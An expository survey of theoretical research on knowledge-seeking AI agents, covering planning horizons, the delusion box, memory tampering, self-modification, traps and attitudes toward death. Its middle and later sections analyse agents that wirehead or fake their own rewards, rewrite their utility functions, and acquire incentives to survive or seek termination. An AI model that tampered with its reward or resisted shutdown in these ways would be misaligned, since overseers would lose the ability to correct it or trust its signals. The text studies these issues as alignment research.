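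Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward at all. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on while the agent waits. With a receding window of two steps, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and waits. At the next step, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It always plans to collect the reward one step later, so it never collects anything. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the first four opportunities at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so it waits for the third and takes it.

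An agent that knows about its inconsistency can do better by treating its later selves as other players in a game. It might then restrict their choices in advance, like a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning because he knows he will be tempted in the evening. Lattimore and Hutter proved that such a game always has an equilibrium, a plan that none of the selves would want to depart from on its own. But there may be several. In the growing-reward example, one equilibrium is to take the reward at any odd-numbered step and the other is to take it at any even-numbered step. Lattimore and Hutter consider the difficulty of choosing between equilibria another reason to use consistent weights. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* takes the same game-theoretic approach to agents whose discount factor changes over time.

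### One envelope

Unlike the growing reward, the amount of information to be gained usually stays the same while the agent waits. For example, suppose an envelope contains a card that is either red or black, and the agent considers both equally likely. Opening the envelope takes one step and yields 1 bit of information. The envelope remains available indefinitely, and there is nothing else to learn.

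With geometric discounting, KL-KSA values opening the envelope now at 1 and one step later at γ, so it opens the envelope immediately. It does the same with the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), but its incentive to do so weakens as it ages. At age 1,000, waiting one step would reduce the envelope's value by only 0.2%.

With a receding window of one step, waiting is worth nothing, so the agent again opens the envelope. With a window of two or more steps, opening it now and opening it at the next step are both worth 1 bit, so the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties lexicographically, by choosing the action that comes first in a list. If "leave" comes before "open", the agent leaves the envelope closed. At the next step, the window has moved forward and the two options are tied again, so the agent makes the same choice and never opens the envelope.

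An agent with a fixed lifetime faces the same ties between waiting and opening the envelope, but only until its last step. At that step waiting has no value, so the agent opens the envelope.

| Horizon | Effective horizon (1% remainder) | Time-consistent? | When the agent opens the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | at most the rest of its life | yes | at its last step or earlier |
| Receding window of H ≥ 2 steps | at most H | no | possibly never |
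| Single step, m ≥ 1 | m + 1 | no | possibly never |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 459 | yes | at once |
| Weights 1/(k(k + 1)) | 99 times its age | yes | at once |

The ties occur only when the agent is running out of things to learn. Suppose there are a hundred such envelopes, the agent can open one per step, and its window is ten steps long. It can open ten envelopes within the window if it starts now but only nine if it waits a step, so it starts now. Once only nine are left, it could open them all even after a one-step pause, and an unlucky tie-break leaves them closed forever. With a fifty-step window, an unlucky tie-break would leave forty-nine closed. Lengthening a receding window can therefore make such an agent learn less.

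Exact ties are easily broken. If there were even a small chance that the envelope would disappear at each step, the agent would open it immediately. A small advantage to waiting would instead make the agent postpone opening it, even without bad luck. For example, the envelope might contain a photograph that keeps developing until the agent looks at it, and that yields 1/2 bit now, 2/3 bits at the next step and so on. These are the numbers from Lattimore and Hutter's example, so an agent with a two-step window would never look.

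The utility function also matters here. An agent that summed −ρ(h) over its entire window would open the envelope at once, because each step it waited would have a utility of −1 instead of −1/2.

### Exploring across a corridor

Sun and colleagues tested whether planning ahead helps an agent gather information. Their simulated world had 60 states, with a cluster of five at each end and a corridor of 50 between them. The agent had two actions, which moved it predictably in the corridor. Inside the clusters, they led to random states with probabilities the agent had to learn, so nearly everything worth learning was at the two ends.

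The experiment compared four explorers. The first chose either action at random with equal probability. The second was greedy and chose the action with the highest expected information gain at the next step, which amounts to a receding window of one step. The third used Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, with information gain as the reward. The fourth planned ahead with geometric discounting.

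Sun and colleagues could not calculate the fourth explorer's best plan exactly, because with 60 possible observations and two actions, a tree ten steps deep has about 6 × 10²⁰ branches. They instead used dynamic programming, which calculates the values of all states together. At every step, the explorer treated its current estimates as the true probabilities and its current expected gains as fixed rewards, although these gains would shrink as it learned. Sun and colleagues proved that the resulting values approach the exact ones over time if every state can be reached from every other.

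In a typical run of 4,000 steps, the far-sighted explorer clearly gathered the most information, especially early on. The greedy explorer also travelled back and forth between the clusters, so it did not get stuck despite its one-step horizon, but it learned more slowly. The random explorer had trouble getting through the corridor. The Q-learner never left the first cluster. It learned everything about the first steps of the corridor in a few attempts, after which those steps brought almost no further reward, and it came to prefer the cluster.

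The comparison between the greedy and the far-sighted explorer is useful because both had the same goal and differed mainly in their horizon. But Sun and colleagues published only a graph of this one run and did not give the discount factor, which matters a great deal in a corridor this long. A gain fifty steps away keeps about 0.5% of its value if γ = 0.9 and about 60% if γ = 0.99.

### Waiting for a larger reward

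In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) also isolated the effect of the horizon, by using AIμ, which maximizes rewards like AIXI but knows its true environment from the start. AIμ had nothing to learn, so any difference in its behaviour had to come from the discounting or the planning method.

At each step, the agent could take an instant reward of 4 or continue along a path that gave no reward until it had continued six times in a row, and then gave 1,000. Each run lasted 200 steps. The agent planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures. It looked ten steps ahead with geometric and hyperbolic discounting, and seven with power-law discounting. At each step, Lamont and colleagues recorded the agent's plan and checked whether its next action followed that plan.

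| Discounting | Total reward | Departures from the previous plan |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric, γ from 0.6 to 1 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, κ from 1 to 1.6 | 792 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | 792 | 200 |
| Hyperbolic, κ from 2 to 3 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Power-law, β = 1.01 | 15,412 | 0 |

With γ = 0.5, the agent switched erratically between the two strategies. With κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take one more instant reward and then set off for the large one, but it never set off. Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating". The agent with power-law discounting took only instant rewards for about 100 steps, then started to collect the large reward from time to time, and eventually pursued only the large reward.

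The geometric results agree with the rewards Lamont and colleagues report. If the reward of 1,000 arrives at the sixth step, it outweighs a steady reward of 4 once γ exceeds about 0.36. If it arrives at the seventh step, γ must exceed about 0.44. The agent switched strategies slightly above these values.

The other results are harder to explain. With κ = 1.8, the hyperbolic formula gives the sixth step a weight of 1/10, so the large reward is worth 100 and ten instant rewards are worth about 9 in total. An exact planner would therefore set off at once, as it would for every other κ in the experiment. A larger κ also reduces the weight of distant rewards and should make the agent more short-sighted, but the opposite happened in the experiment. On its first step, an agent with power-law discounting should value the large reward at about 160 and seven instant rewards at about 10, so the formula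 does not explain its 100 short-sighted steps. Either the sampling was inaccurate or the program used a different formula from the one in the paper. In the runs, one planner procrastinated forever and another became more far-sighted with age, but these runs are poor evidence about which discount functions cause such behavior.

### The horizon in the goal and the depth of the search

The horizon function is part of the agent's goal and sets how much the agent values each later step. The implementation separately limits the search depth, which is how many steps ahead the program can examine before it has to act. With β = 1.01, the goal of Lamont's agent had an effective horizon of about 10²⁰⁰ times the agent's age, but its planner searched only seven steps ahead.

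A planner that stops after N steps behaves as if all later weights were zero, which in effect places a receding window over whatever horizon function its designer chose. For example, the knowledge-seeking agents in the maze experiments of Aslanides, Leike and Hutter had an effective horizon of 459 steps but planned only six steps ahead. Those six steps carry about 6% of the total weight. The experiments are therefore evidence about agents with a very short window, and much weaker evidence about agents that plan for the next few hundred steps.

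Cutting off the search can also make a consistent agent inconsistent, because the window moves at each step. Lattimore and Hutter showed that if utility is between 0 and 1 at each step and the search depth is N, the agent's later changes of plan lower its value by at most the sum of the original weights from step N to step 2N − 2. This loss is measured with the shortened weights the agent had at the start. For γ = 0.99 and a depth of six, the limit is about 80% of the highest possible value, so it guarantees very little. For a depth of 459, which is the effective horizon, it is about 1%, so searching that far is enough to make the problem negligible.

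In practice, a shallow search often does little harm. Lattimore and Hutter note that many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth but seldom procrastinate seriously, presumably because few games have a reward that keeps growing slightly as the player waits. Some planning methods have no fixed depth. For example, the dynamic programming that Sun and colleagues used accounts for the entire discounted future.

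More computing power can lengthen the search, but it doesn't change the horizon function. If an agent chooses a nearby drawer over a distant library because its planner searches only five steps ahead, a faster computer may lead it to choose the library. An agent whose goal gives no weight to anything beyond five steps will still choose the drawer, however much computing power it has.

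## Why faking observations yields no knowledge

A knowledge-seeker values what its observations reveal, so Ring and Orseau examined whether it would cheat by creating surprising observations for itself. They imagined a device called the delusion box, which lets an agent alter what it observes. They argued that agents seeking rewards, goals or correct predictions would all use the box to deceive themselves, but that a knowledge-seeker would not.

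### The delusion box

The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. Each of the agent's actions has two parts. One part acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program for the box. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box runs the agent's program d on it, and the agent receives the result:

o = d(oᵉ)

At first, the program passes every observation through unchanged. A robot could achieve something similar by taping a photograph over its camera.

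Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read the program, so it responds only to the other part of the action. The agent does not know at first that there is a box, but they assume it has explored enough to believe that the box exists as firmly as each argument requires.

The box is a general model of wireheading, a term that comes from an experiment James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Rats pressed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of their brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the box precisely analogous to wireheading for agents that receive rewards. Other agents have nothing that corresponds exactly to the rat's wire, but he thinks the box naturally extends the idea to them.

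### Three agents that would use the box

In Statement 1, Ring and Orseau claim that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. Its reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum, and leave the rest of the observation unchanged.

Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if not, so it expects at least P. If it doesn't try, it gets r̄ if the box exists and at best 1 if not, so it expects at most P · r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

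P > P · r̄ + (1 − P)

which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The agent uses the box once it is more than 2/3 sure that the box exists if r̄ = 0.5, or about 91% sure if r̄ = 0.9. It may well use the box at a lower probability, because the calculation makes the most favourable assumptions about leaving the box alone. If the agent expected 0.5 from honest behaviour whether or not there was a box, it would use the box at any probability above 1/2. A longer window does not change these thresholds, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same number.

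The assumption about exploration matters here because a reward-seeker that stops exploring too soon may never discover the box, and so never use it.

The goal-seeking agent (Statement 2) receives a utility of 1 once, when its observations satisfy its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose it needs l steps to achieve the goal in the inner environment, but the box can produce satisfying observations in n steps. If P is the probability that the box works, trying it is worth at least P · 2⁻ⁿ, while achieving the goal in the inner environment is worth 2⁻ˡ. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ˡ. If l is 20 and n is 5, a probability of about 0.00003 is enough. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99 instead of 1/2, would also use the box, but only once P exceeded 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%.

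The prediction-seeking agent (Statement 3) receives utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A universal predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it can predict a world q with starting weight ρ(q), because each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight. Suppose all worlds with a delusion box have a combined starting weight of 1/16, and the true world among them has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰. The agent then makes about four errors before it concludes that there is a box, but about fifty before it can predict the world behind it. Because using the box leads to fewer errors, the agent programs it to show the same observation at every step.

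Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker's behaviour to drug use, but point out that this agent can still reason and see the world. The other two agents must replace their entire observation, so they can no longer see the world.

### Why the knowledge-seeker gains nothing

According to Statement 4, the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". If it programs the box to output 0 at every step, every world with a box produces the same observations, so the agent can never tell these worlds apart. In the example above, ρ(h) then cannot fall below 1/16, whereas real observations could bring it down towards 2⁻⁵⁰. Since the agent's utility is −ρ(h), it prefers the real observations.

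In his interview with MIRI, Orseau said that knowledge "cannot be faked". An agent can give itself a false reward but not new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put in front of its own sensors.

The same argument works for KL-KSA, and information theory makes it more exact. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) writes KL-KSA's value as the mutual information between the agent's future observations and its environment, which is another name for the expected information gain. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, states that processing an observation cannot increase the information it carries about its source:

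I(environment; d(oᵉ)) ≤ I(environment; oᵉ)

This is easiest to see if there is no randomness. If two worlds would produce the same observation, any program will turn it into the same output, so the output cannot distinguish them. The program can only lose information, by turning different observations into the same output.

For example, an agent has to find a coin in one of eight boxes. It puts four boxes on each side of a scale and sees which side is heavier. Before the result reaches the agent, the delusion box runs one of four programs.

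| Program | Surprise | Information about the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the result through | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Swap "left" and "right" | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always report "left" | 0 | 0 |
| Report "left" or "right" at random | 1 bit | 0 |

The second program loses no information because the agent knows about the swap and can undo it. KL-KSA is therefore indifferent between the first two programs and might leave the second one running. It has reason to avoid only programs that destroy information, not the box itself.

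### The same result at every horizon

The inequality covers a single observation, but an agent plans many steps ahead and chooses later actions based on what it sees. For any plan that uses the box, a second agent could take the same actions in the inner environment, leave its observations unchanged, and work out what the box would have shown. It would then have all the information the first agent has, and possibly more, so at every future step it could expect to know at least as much.

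Real observations are therefore at least as good as faked ones under all the horizon functions in the previous section. An agent with a single-step weight cares only about what it will know at one step, and the copying agent expects to know at least as much then. Windows, fixed lifetimes and discounting never give a later gain more weight than an earlier one, so the agent cannot benefit from delaying what it learns. An agent whose weights rose over time could have a reason to cover its camera today to delay a discovery until tomorrow, but it would still want the discovery to be real.

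A knowledge-seeker that looks one step ahead therefore has no more reason to deceive itself than one that looks a million steps ahead. A reward-seeker that is certain of the box can get the maximum reward from it at any horizon. The difference between the two kinds of agent comes from their utility functions.

The horizon can still determine whether an agent is indifferent between real and faked observations. Suppose an agent with a five-step window is in the middle of a long, empty corridor that it already knows perfectly. Nothing it could see in that time would teach it anything, so a blank picture is worth as much to it as the real view. If it breaks ties by taking the first action on a list, it might cover its camera and leave it covered. An agent with a longer window would value reaching the library at the end of the corridor and being able to see there.

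### When a short delusion is worthwhile

Statement 4 rules out only consistent use of the box, and there are good reasons for a knowledge-seeker to try it. The copying argument applies only if the agent already knows what the box does. If the agent doesn't know, using the box is an experiment. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a device rewrites its observations, and it programs the device to show a plain blue screen. If it sees blue, it has found a delusion box, and if it sees the usual view, it has ruled one out. Either way, it gains 1 bit. If it was already 99% sure that the box existed, the test would yield only about 0.08 bits, and repeating it after a clear result would yield none.

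The agent may also accept a delusion in order to learn something later, but only if we drop the assumption that the inner environment cannot detect the program. For example, a guard might admit a robot to an archive only if the robot keeps its camera covered during the ten-step walk there. A knowledge-seeker with a five-step window would refuse, because it would count only steps with the camera covered, while one with a fifty-step window might agree. So a longer horizon can make an agent accept more time without real observations, provided it expects to learn enough afterwards.

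### How strong the argument is

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) says that Ring and Orseau's arguments for the first three statements "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". The argument for Statement 4 has a further gap, because it covers only an agent that already knows the true environment and plans with that knowledge, while its utility still depends on the starting weights ρ. This agent knows what it will see, but values observations by how much they would teach an agent that started out ignorant. Ring and Orseau say only that they expect the learning agent to behave similarly.

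Orseau's convergence proof gives some support to this expectation, but it is a long-run result and doesn't establish what the agent does early on. The copying argument is more useful here because it relies only on the agent's own beliefs and applies as soon as the agent understands the box.

The argument about the entropy-seeking agent also requires that the box contain no randomness. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that the agent may prefer real observations if the box's programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. With a random program, the agent in the coin example would get 1 bit of surprise per step forever, while the scale stops surprising it after three weighings. The agent would then have good reason to use the box permanently. Orseau conceded that one could call this self-delusion. It is an addiction to noise, which KL-KSA does not have.

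Orseau's explanation also assumes unlimited computing power. A real machine could have the box print the trillionth digit of π without knowing it in advance. It would then learn something about mathematics but nothing about which world it is in. An agent that estimated its information gain crudely might not distinguish between the two kinds of learning.

The agent must also take its own actions into account when interpreting what it sees. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates this with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change the agent's belief that there is milk in it, but seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of its eyes while opening the door would be a delusion. A knowledge-seeker learns nothing from seeing the picture if it knows it put the picture there, but it would mistake the picture for evidence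 if its environment class contained no world with such pictures.

Two other designs are evidence against Orseau's tentative suggestion that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial goal an agent cannot fake. Hibbard's agents infer a model of the world from their observations and apply their utility function to that model. He explains that he cares about his dogs' happiness, so a false picture of happy dogs would not satisfy him. Everitt and Hutter's agent treats its reward as evidence about what it ought to value. It considers only actions after which the rewards it expects to observe match those it would expect from an honest source. A chess-playing agent of this kind would therefore not consider making its sensor report victory regardless of what happens on the board. However, Hibbard demonstrates his design by example and does not prove a general result, and Everitt and Hutter analyse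 only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

### Erasing and relearning

A knowledge-seeker might also try to deceive itself by changing its memory. Once the agent has found the coin, it has gained 3 bits and has nothing left to learn. If it could erase its memory, it could find the coin again and gain another 3 bits.

Whether the agent would do this depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose that erasing takes one step, each weighing takes another and yields 1 bit, and γ = 0.9. If the agent judges the future by its present beliefs, relearning is worth nothing, because it already knows how each weighing will turn out. If it instead counts the gains it will experience under its later beliefs, one round is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 bits, and repeating the cycle forever is worth about 7.1 bits. If it also counts the 3 bits it loses by erasing its memory, one round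 is worth −0.56 bits, so it does not erase its memory.

The planning recursion computes utility from the whole history, including everything before the erasure, so it corresponds to the first case. But a programmer could accidentally build the second kind of agent by calculating information gain at each step from whatever was in memory at the time. With a horizon of one step, erasing its memory would be worth no more to that agent than doing nothing, but with a horizon of two or more steps, it would start the cycle.

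In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved related results about agents that can change themselves. In their model, each action also selects the agent's next utility function or its next policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. They compared three ways of evaluating the future.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Assumes it will act on | Attitude to changing itself |
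|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its later utility function | its current policy (or its later one) | seeks changes that make everything look good |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | its current utility function | its later policy | makes only harmless changes |

In one example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. The hedonistic version uses the bug. The realistic version predicts that it would then stop trying to win, which is a loss by its current utility function, so it leaves the function alone. The ignorant version might damage itself by accident because it does not realize that the change would affect its later behaviour.

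Everitt and colleagues mention knowledge-seeking as a possible utility function. Their theorems do not cover memory directly, because they assume that changes to the agent leave its beliefs intact, but one can treat erasing memory as switching to a policy that ignores everything before a certain date. A realistic knowledge-seeker would reject this policy if it could still learn something within its horizon, because its successor would waste time repeating old experiments. Otherwise it would be indifferent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that the reassuring result for perfectly rational agents does not hold when rationality is bounded, so a real machine might still harm itself in this way.

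### When something else edits the memory

The environment could also change the agent's memory without its consent. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) asks whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could detect this. Sometimes it can, because if its memory contains an action it would never have taken in that situation, the record must be false.

But an environment can avoid this mistake. It might let the agent's record grow by ten steps, delete the last five, change the final remaining observation, and repeat the cycle. The agent would have taken every action on record, so nothing looks wrong. After 1,000 steps, the agent remembers about 500. It could spend much of its life rediscovering things while its record shows steady progress. Orseau's claim that knowledge cannot be faked therefore assumes that the agent's memory is safe from tampering.

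A reliable clock would expose missing steps, so the environment would have to replace them with invented ones. Orseau and Ring argue that it could do this indefinitely to reward-seekers and prediction-seekers, because their behaviour eventually becomes predictable in some environments, which can then fill in the actions they would have taken. But if an environment could always predict a knowledge-seeker's next action, a second environment could differ from the first only in what happens after actions the agent does not take. The agent would never discover the difference, which contradicts Orseau's convergence proof. Orseau and Ring conclude that an environment can alter a knowledge-seeker's memory only a finite number of times without leaving inconsistencies.

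This argument is also informal, and Orseau and Ring admit a gap in it. A forger might not need to predict the agent's actions if it could change an existing record into a different but equally consistent one.

### A case for building knowledge-seekers

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent "may be best suited to implement an Artificial General Intelligence". They reason that the other three agents care only about some internal value and have no inherent interest in the world, so making their utility functions behave as intended may take much work. The knowledge-seeker is interested in every part of its environment, especially the complex parts. Ring and Orseau also argue that it does not become an agent that merely tries to survive, even if the environment can destroy it.

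Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeker has a very specialized utility function and horizon, whereas people will want to build agents for many other purposes. A hospital that needs a machine to treat patients cannot use one designed only to gain knowledge. Ring and Orseau recommend the knowledge-seeker because it behaves "in accordance with its design", which means that it keeps investigating the real world. This is a narrow standard for a general AI, because an agent that gains nothing from false observations may still take apart a working power station to see what is inside.

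## Survival, traps and shutdown

An agent that takes apart a working power station may destroy itself, and a destroyed agent learns nothing more. A knowledge-seeker therefore has a reason to survive, although survival is not part of its utility function. The more the agent expects to learn within its horizon, the stronger this reason is.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

Ring and Orseau model an agent that its world can destroy by placing the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. A computer outside the environment, which they assume is infinitely fast, runs whatever program is stored there. At each step, the agent chooses an action for the inner environment and a program for the delusion box, and proposes a program for its own next step. The environment then returns an observation and the program that will actually run next.

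This makes the agent mortal, because it can lose the program that pursues its goal. The planning recursion has to allow for that possibility:

vₜ(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + vₜ(h′, c(h′))]

Here h′ is the history hao, c is the program the environment returns as part of o, and c(h′) is the action this program will choose. In the original recursion, the agent assumed it would take the best available action at every later step. Now it works out what its future program will do, even if that program chooses badly. Suppose a knowledge-seeker expects the environment to replace its program in three steps with one that always stands still. It then counts what it will learn in those three steps, plus whatever a motionless machine would see afterwards.

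For comparison, Ring and Orseau introduce a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 at every step at which its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise. It explores only as far as exploring helps it avoid danger, and they claim in Statement 5 that it will stop exploring in some environments. Their argument uses an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0. The deletion is like a negative reward, so once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless or useful, the agent will not find out. Orseau had used the same reasoning to prove that AIXI stops exploring.

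According to Statement 6, the optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can become equivalent to the survival agent. The argument covers a special case in which the environment can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The reward-seeker can use the box to give itself the maximum reward at every step as long as it keeps its own program, but it loses that reward if it becomes the simpleton. Its utility is therefore 1 exactly when its program is intact, just like the survival agent's.

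The goal-seeking agent is harder to classify. It might first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box, or it might pursue its goal in the inner environment if that is not too dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent faces what Ring and Orseau call a cruel dilemma. If the box replaces all its observations, it can predict them perfectly but cannot see threats.

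### Survival as a means of learning

In Statement 7, Ring and Orseau claim that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. They argue this for a simpler, surprise-seeking agent, which receives a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that an agent whose program has changed receives a constant, predictable observation, so the agent must be intact to be surprised. But an intact agent can also sit in an empty room where nothing surprises it. A survival agent could stay in that room forever without losing utility, while a surprise-seeking agent would have a reason to leave.

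Suppose that, in a variation on the environment from Statement 5, action 0 reveals 3 bits before the environment deletes the agent's program for one step, while reading a book gives 1 bit per step. A knowledge-seeker that counts the next two steps equally takes action 0, because it then learns 3 bits instead of 2. A survival agent with the same beliefs keeps reading.

Statement 7 is a fairly weak claim because it compares utility functions, and agents with different utility functions can still behave the same way. In a world where an intact agent learns something at every step, a surprise-seeker and a survival agent would both do whatever keeps them intact. Ring and Orseau accept that the knowledge-seeker also tries to survive, and write that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous".

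A knowledge-seeking agent's horizon determines how strongly it avoids death. If the agent puts all its weight on time t + m, whatever it learned before dying still counts then, so it loses only what it would have learned between its death and time t + m. If m is 0, the agent counts only the next observation and has no reason to avoid dying immediately afterwards.

### Traps

An agent can also lose its ability to observe and act while its program stays intact. In his interview with MIRI, Orseau gives the example of an anvil falling on a robot. Even if the agent's program lies outside the environment, the robot's sensors and limbs are inside it, so the agent can predict that the anvil would destroy them. The agent would then be in a trap, where every observation is the same whatever it does.

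An agent whose goal was to predict all its possible futures might jump into such a trap on purpose, since constant observations are easy to predict. Orseau told MIRI that a knowledge-seeking agent would see no value in doing so. Inside the trap, all the environments that the agent still considers possible make the same prediction. None of them differs from their average, so the formula for expected information gain gives zero at every step.

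This agrees with Orseau and colleagues' finding that KL-KSA, which they define for any countable environment class, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

An entropy-seeking agent is less safe, because its attraction to noise can lead it into a trap. For example, it may well walk into a room with a detuned television even if the door locks behind anyone who enters.

No knowledge-seeker can avoid a trap it does not recognize. If the agent is almost certain that a corridor leads to a library, it has good reason to enter, even if the corridor actually leads under the anvil.

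A trap can be worth entering even if its value is zero once the agent is inside. In Orseau's example, the agent learns nothing from the moment it is trapped, but some traps are informative on the way in. A probe that falls into a volcano may send back excellent pictures before it melts. Whether the agent expects to learn more from the fall than from staying away depends on how far ahead it looks.

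### A pit worth 8 bits

In an invented example, an agent in a library can keep reading forever and gain 1 bit of information at every step. It can also jump into a pit, which takes one step and gives 8 bits, after which it learns nothing more.

Suppose the pit is open only now. An agent with a receding window of H steps can learn H bits by reading or 8 bits by jumping, so it jumps if H is less than 8. With geometric discounting, reading forever is worth

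1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is less than 8 if γ is below 0.875. At γ = 0.875, the effective horizon is 35 steps, over four times as long as the eight-step window that gives the same result. The later steps count for so little that an agent with a horizon of over thirty steps may still throw away an endless supply of books.

If the pit stays open, the agent can also read for a while and jump later. An agent with a fixed lifetime reads until its last step and then jumps, because it has no later steps to lose and the jump gives it 8 bits instead of 1.

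With geometric discounting, the threshold stays the same. Reading for one step and then jumping is worth 1 + 8γ, which is more than 8 only if γ is above 0.875. Below that value, the agent jumps at once. Above it, reading forever is always better than jumping, so the agent never jumps.

An agent with a receding window of two or more steps plans to jump but never does. With a ten-step window, its best plan is to read for nine steps and jump at the tenth, which yields 17 bits in total. One step later, the window has moved, and the best plan is again to read for nine steps before jumping. This inconsistency keeps the agent alive here, and it is the same one that can stop an agent from opening an envelope.

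| Horizon | Pit open only now | Pit stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | jumps if fewer than 8 steps remain | jumps at its last step |
| Receding window of H steps | jumps if H < 8 | jumps at once if H = 1, otherwise keeps postponing |
| Geometric | jumps if γ < 0.875 | jumps at once if γ < 0.875, otherwise never |
| Weights 1/(k(k + 1)) | jumps if its age is below 7 | jumps at once if its age is below 7, otherwise never |

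Some agents therefore become more careful with age, and others less. An agent with a fixed lifetime becomes less careful because it has less to lose as its end approaches. An agent with the power-law weights in the last row becomes more careful because all the remaining steps together count t + 1 times as much as the next one, where t is the agent's age. Reading forever is therefore worth more than the pit once this agent is more than seven steps old.

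A shallow search can be as dangerous as a short horizon. An agent with γ = 0.99 values reading forever at 100 bits. But if its planner looks only six steps ahead, it counts less than 6 bits from reading, so the agent jumps into a pit that is open only now.

The result also depends on the unlimited supply of books, because a long horizon protects an information-seeking agent only while it has enough left to learn elsewhere. If the library had only 5 bits left, an agent would jump into the closing pit even if it weighted all future steps equally. If the pit stayed open, an agent with γ = 0.99 would finish the books and then jump.

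### Curious agents in video games

Researchers have seen a similar incentive to survive in agents trained to be curious. Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained neural networks in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, for *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). Each agent's only reward was its error in predicting the consequences of its actions. This error measures surprise rather than information gain, so these agents are closer to the entropy-seeking agent than to KL-KSA.

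The researchers also hid the signal that marks the end of a game, because an agent can learn too much from it about how to score. In Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent rewarded only with one point for each step it stayed alive would achieve a high score. Without the signal, dying was just another change on the screen, and the agent's expected future rewards continued into the next game.

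Burda and colleagues found that the agents nevertheless avoided dying, because death returned them to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, hitting more bricks makes the remaining pattern more complicated and therefore more interesting to the agent, while losing the last life restores the familiar wall. Curious agents also scored higher than random agents in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the program encoded the screen.

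However, death only returned the agents to the start, where they could keep learning, and they avoided it because it was boring. If each death had led to an unfamiliar level, the same reward could have encouraged them to die as often as possible. The finding supports the idea that curiosity can make an agent protect itself, but it is not evidence about how an agent treats permanent death.

### Death as missing probability

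A permanent end can also mean that the agent receives no further observations. It then cannot act again, because it chooses each action in response to what it has just observed. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the probability missing from the universal prior's predictions as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying in this way at the next step.

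For an agent that maximizes rewards, missing probability is provably equivalent to a permanent state in which every reward is 0. When the agent averages over possible observations, the missing probability adds nothing to the total, just as a reward of 0 at every later step would. This value of 0 follows from the averaging, so nobody has to program it into the agent.

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally has no effect on an agent's choices, but here it can make the agent prefer death. Suppose an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 expects to receive 0.6 per step if it stays alive. Death is worth 0, so it prefers to live. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the agent expects −0.4 per step while death is still worth 0, so it prefers to die. Martin and colleagues prove both cases for an agent that knows its true environment and has an action that is certain to kill it. With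 non-negative rewards, the agent avoids that action if some alternative has a positive value. With negative rewards, it takes such an action as soon as one is available.

Which case applies to a knowledge-seeker depends on how it scores information. With ordinary probabilities, the expected information gain is never negative, so KL-KSA values survival at least as much as death. The two have equal value if the agent expects to learn nothing within its horizon. For example, an agent with a five-step horizon is indifferent to dying in the middle of a long corridor it already knows.

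Ring and Orseau's utility, −ρ(h), is always negative. If their agent treated missing probability as death, certain death would be worth 0, the highest value it could get, and the agent would seek it. Changing the utility to 1 − ρ(h) would reverse this preference. The problem doesn't affect Statement 7, because a rewritten agent in that argument still receives observations.

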